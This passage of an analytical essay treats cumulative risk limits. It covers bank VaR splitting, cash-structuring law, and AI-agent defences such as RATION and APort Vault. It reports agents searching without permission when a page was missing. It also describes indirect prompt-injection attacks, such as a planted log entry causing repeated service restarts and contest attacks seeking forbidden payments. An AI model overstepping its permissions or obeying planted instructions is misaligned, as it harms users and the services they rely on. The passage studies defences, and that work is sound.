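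The second unit lowers VaR by about 69, so a fee of 70 stops the firm from splitting at all. (A real fee could be smaller, because holding 100 of extra capital costs a firm much less than spending 100. If capital costs 10% a year, an annual fee of 7 would have the same effect.)

The fee needed to deter splitting grows with the firm's exposure. If the mean loss were 1,000 instead of 100, a firm facing a fee of 50 would create twenty units instead of two. A fixed fee therefore deters small firms but barely affects large ones, which can do the most damage. Galichon's proposed penalty for complexity would need to account for this.

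A fixed fee per account deters splitting more effectively when the tail level is stricter. At the 5% level, hiding the shipment loss of 100 takes two extra accounts, so splitting is profitable if each costs less than 50. At the 1% level, it takes eleven, so each must cost less than about 9.

Adding an AI agent costs little because an operator can start another copy of the same software. For costs to limit splitting, the operator would have to add a charge or a quota, and a quota also requires counting the agents.

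### Two bank failures

Two well-known cases show banks reducing the risk that they had to report or hold capital against, but neither used the shipment scheme.

In January 2012, an investment unit of the US bank JPMorgan exceeded its VaR limit. The bank then approved a new model that roughly halved the unit's reported VaR. The unit's position in credit derivatives, which pay out depending on whether borrowers default, kept growing and lost about $6 billion that year. The new model understated the risk without anyone having to split the position. Calculating one total across positions wouldn't have helped, because the same model would have made that total too low as well.

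The other case did involve separate companies. Before 2007, large banks set up *conduits*, which borrowed for short periods and bought mortgages and other loans. The banks promised to support the conduits, but capital rules treated these promises as much less risky than the loans. When lenders withdrew in 2007, many banks kept their promises and took the losses. A bank could therefore lower its capital requirement while keeping most of the risk.

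The conduits took on exposure that the rules didn't count. Exploiting this gap didn't require mutually exclusive losses or exact probabilities, and a better risk measure applied to the same incomplete accounts would have missed the same exposure.

### Adding up cash payments

US cash-reporting law deals with splitting more directly. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Without a further rule, someone with $18,000 could avoid the report by making two deposits of $9,000.

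The regulations require a bank to treat several cash deposits as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. For example, two such deposits of $9,000 at different branches on the same day count as $18,000. The same rule applies to withdrawals.

This total covers only one bank and one day, but dividing transactions to avoid the report is a separate crime, known as *structuring*, regardless of the amounts or the number of days or banks involved. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

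The two rules work differently:

| | Adding up transactions | The offence of structuring |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | Amounts, person and date | The purpose of dividing the money |
| Period | One business day | No fixed period |
| Who applies it | The bank, at the time | Prosecutors, afterwards |

In 1994 the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank's report to the government, was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report. The offence can apply even if the money was earned legally. After complaints about this, Congress passed a law in 2019 restricting when the IRS can seize such money.

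Someone could also divide cash among several companies. Under Treasury guidance, a bank should presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. But common ownership is a reason to look more closely, and the bank should combine the businesses' transactions if it finds that they don't operate independently, for example because they share staff and pay each other's bills.

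An operator of AI agents can copy the first rule fairly easily by keeping a single combined total for everyone acting on the same person's behalf. The second rule is harder to copy because it depends on purpose. An automatic total also works when agents exceed a joint limit without any clear sign of planning, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

### A running count for each request

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies cumulative limits to AI agents. All eleven authors list the AI company Perplexity as an affiliation. The paper mainly addresses *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that an agent reads. In one example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

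Before a task begins, RATION uses a language model to extract limits from the user's request, such as a permitted email recipient or a maximum of three emails. The model also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Ordinary software then checks every action the agent proposes. Two kinds of limit apply to running totals:

- *Explicit totals* come from the request. If an action would exceed one, the software blocks it.
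- *Behavioural thresholds* cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone else, and the amount of text the model processes. Each is set by default at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs. If the agent would exceed a threshold, the software holds the action and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half.

Explicit totals are therefore real limits, unlike behavioural thresholds, which only prompt a rethink. RATION doesn't combine its counts into one risk score or estimate the probability or size of a loss, so these aren't tail-risk thresholds. They are closer to the $40 cap in the experiment by Ma and colleagues.

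Du and colleagues tested RATION on four collections of simulated tasks and attacks. They used GPT-5.4 for the first and GPT-4.1 for the others:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7%, 16.5% | 65.7%, 69.1% | 80.7%, 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7%, 1.4% | 55.1%, 57.3% | 68.3%, 63.3% |
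| AgentDojo | 62.5%, 0.0% | 58.2%, 76.9% | 86.0%, 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8%, 0.0% | 47.5%, 59.0% | 77.8%, 80.0% |

None of the 13 other defences they tested had both a lower attack rate and a higher rate of completed tasks under attack.

These results combine limits on totals with rules about single actions. To separate them, Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time, using the telecommunications part of DTap and all of AgentDyn:

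| Controls | Successful attacks, DTap telecommunications | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also explicit totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also behavioural thresholds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The rate fell by 35.9 percentage points on the telecommunications tasks, and the two kinds of cumulative limit account for 2.5 of those points. On AgentDyn, they account for 17.8 of 52.3 points. Rules about single actions produced most of the reduction in both cases. These shares depend partly on the order in which the controls were added, since a later control could only stop attacks that the earlier ones had missed.

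Cumulative limits may also help when nobody is attacking the agent. In another test, a web page the agent needed was missing, and the agent sometimes responded by searching places without permission. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 83.3% of runs without a defence and in none with RATION. But the test had only 12 tasks, so the true rate with RATION could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

On the telecommunications tasks, when automated attackers could adapt to RATION over many attempts, their success rate rose from 6.4% to between 12.0% and 15.7%. All of these successes exploited a part of the agent's configuration that RATION treats as trustworthy. With that part protected, the rate fell to 1.2%.

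RATION adds up the steps within one task execution, which lasts from the user's request until the task ends. Each new request starts new counts, so RATION doesn't keep a total across executions. The general approach Du and colleagues advocate could also set a limit for a longer-lived entity, such as a user or an agent, but they don't test that.

### A payment check outside the model

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests software that checks each payment an AI agent requests against a fixed policy before any money moves. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software and has published the data so that others can repeat most of the analysis.

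The test uses 4,371 attacks that people wrote for a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which they tried to get an AI banking agent to make forbidden payments. Uchibeke replayed them to 14 models in a simulated bank, with and without the check. The main results come from the three policy levels that allow some recipients and forbid others:

| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
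| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check reached zero failures while still allowing some payments. But the test runs aren't independent, because many of them replay attacks from the same contest session. The 140 failures came from 24 of 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Allowing for this, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the failure rate with the check at 0.38% of sessions.

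This test is evidence for a rule about recipients, but it provides little evidence about cumulative limits. The policies include caps on single payments and on daily totals, but of the 187 transfers that the check refused, 148 had a forbidden recipient and only 13 broke a limit. The test also included no ordinary customers, so it can't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate payment.

The paper doesn't specify whether the daily cap applies to one conversation, one agent or every agent with access to the account. That choice determines what the cap can prevent:

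| Rule | What it adds up | Whose total | When the count restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reporting | Cash paid in, or cash paid out | One person at one bank | Every business day |
| Ma and colleagues' revised payment system | Compensation | One customer | Every quarter |
| RATION | Actions, text and amounts limited by the request | One agent's work on one request | With every request |
| APort Vault's daily cap | Payments | Not specified | Every day |

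The quarterly cap of $40 per customer in Ma and colleagues' system protects against overpaying one customer, but a company with a million customers could still pay out $40 million in a quarter. If the company's main worry is a fault that affects every customer, it also needs a cap on total payouts across all customers.

### Why the size of a fleet matters

Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents at once, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident on any given day. Both figures are assumptions. If the incidents are independent, the number of agents has the following effect:

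| Agents | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One every 27 years | 0.01% |
| 100 | One every 100 days | 1% |
| 1,000 | One every 10 days | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | Three a day | 95% |

A cap on each agent's risk gives the same result for all four rows. To expect no more than one incident a year from the largest fleet, the company would have to reduce each agent's daily risk to about one in 11 million.

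Verifying the original figure by testing one agent would also be hard. The agent would have to run for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without an incident before a tester could be 95% confident that its daily risk is below one in 10,000. The full fleet accumulates that much running time every day, so a company may learn the true risk only after deployment.

The agents' failures might not be independent, especially if they run the same model and read the same material. In the extreme case, one fault affects all 30,000 on the same day, and such a day has a probability of one in 10,000. The average is still three incidents a day, but the tail measures for the fleet change in opposite directions:

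| Incidents per day | VaR at the 5% level | ES at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 | about 7 |
| All from one shared fault | 0 | 60 |

A company that limited the fleet's VaR would see the shared fault as an improvement, even though it could cause 30,000 incidents in one day.

Limits on each unit can work if the regulator accounts for the number of units when setting them. At the US aviation standard of one failure in a billion flight-hours, a hundred million flight-hours would produce an average of 0.1 failures. A company can add AI agents much faster than an airline can add aircraft, so a limit that is strict enough this year may be too loose next year.

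### What a developer's threshold covers

Frontier AI companies usually set capability thresholds per model. Running 30,000 copies doesn't change the test result, so a developer can't pass by spreading its deployment across more agents. But the thresholds also don't limit the number of copies, and testing one copy could miss capabilities that only a team of agents has.

A numerical limit on risk would have to specify its unit. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that all the risks in these examples are independent:

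- *Per deployment*: a developer offers one model through two products, each with a risk of 0.8%. Both pass, although the model's total risk is about 1.6%.
- *Per model*: a developer has five models, each with a risk of 0.8%. All five pass, although the developer's total risk is about 3.9%.
- *Per developer*: the developer with five models fails. But if ten developers each stay exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6% a year.

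If the limit is meant to protect the public, the regulator would have to set a total for all developers and divide it among them, as with the drone's risk budget.
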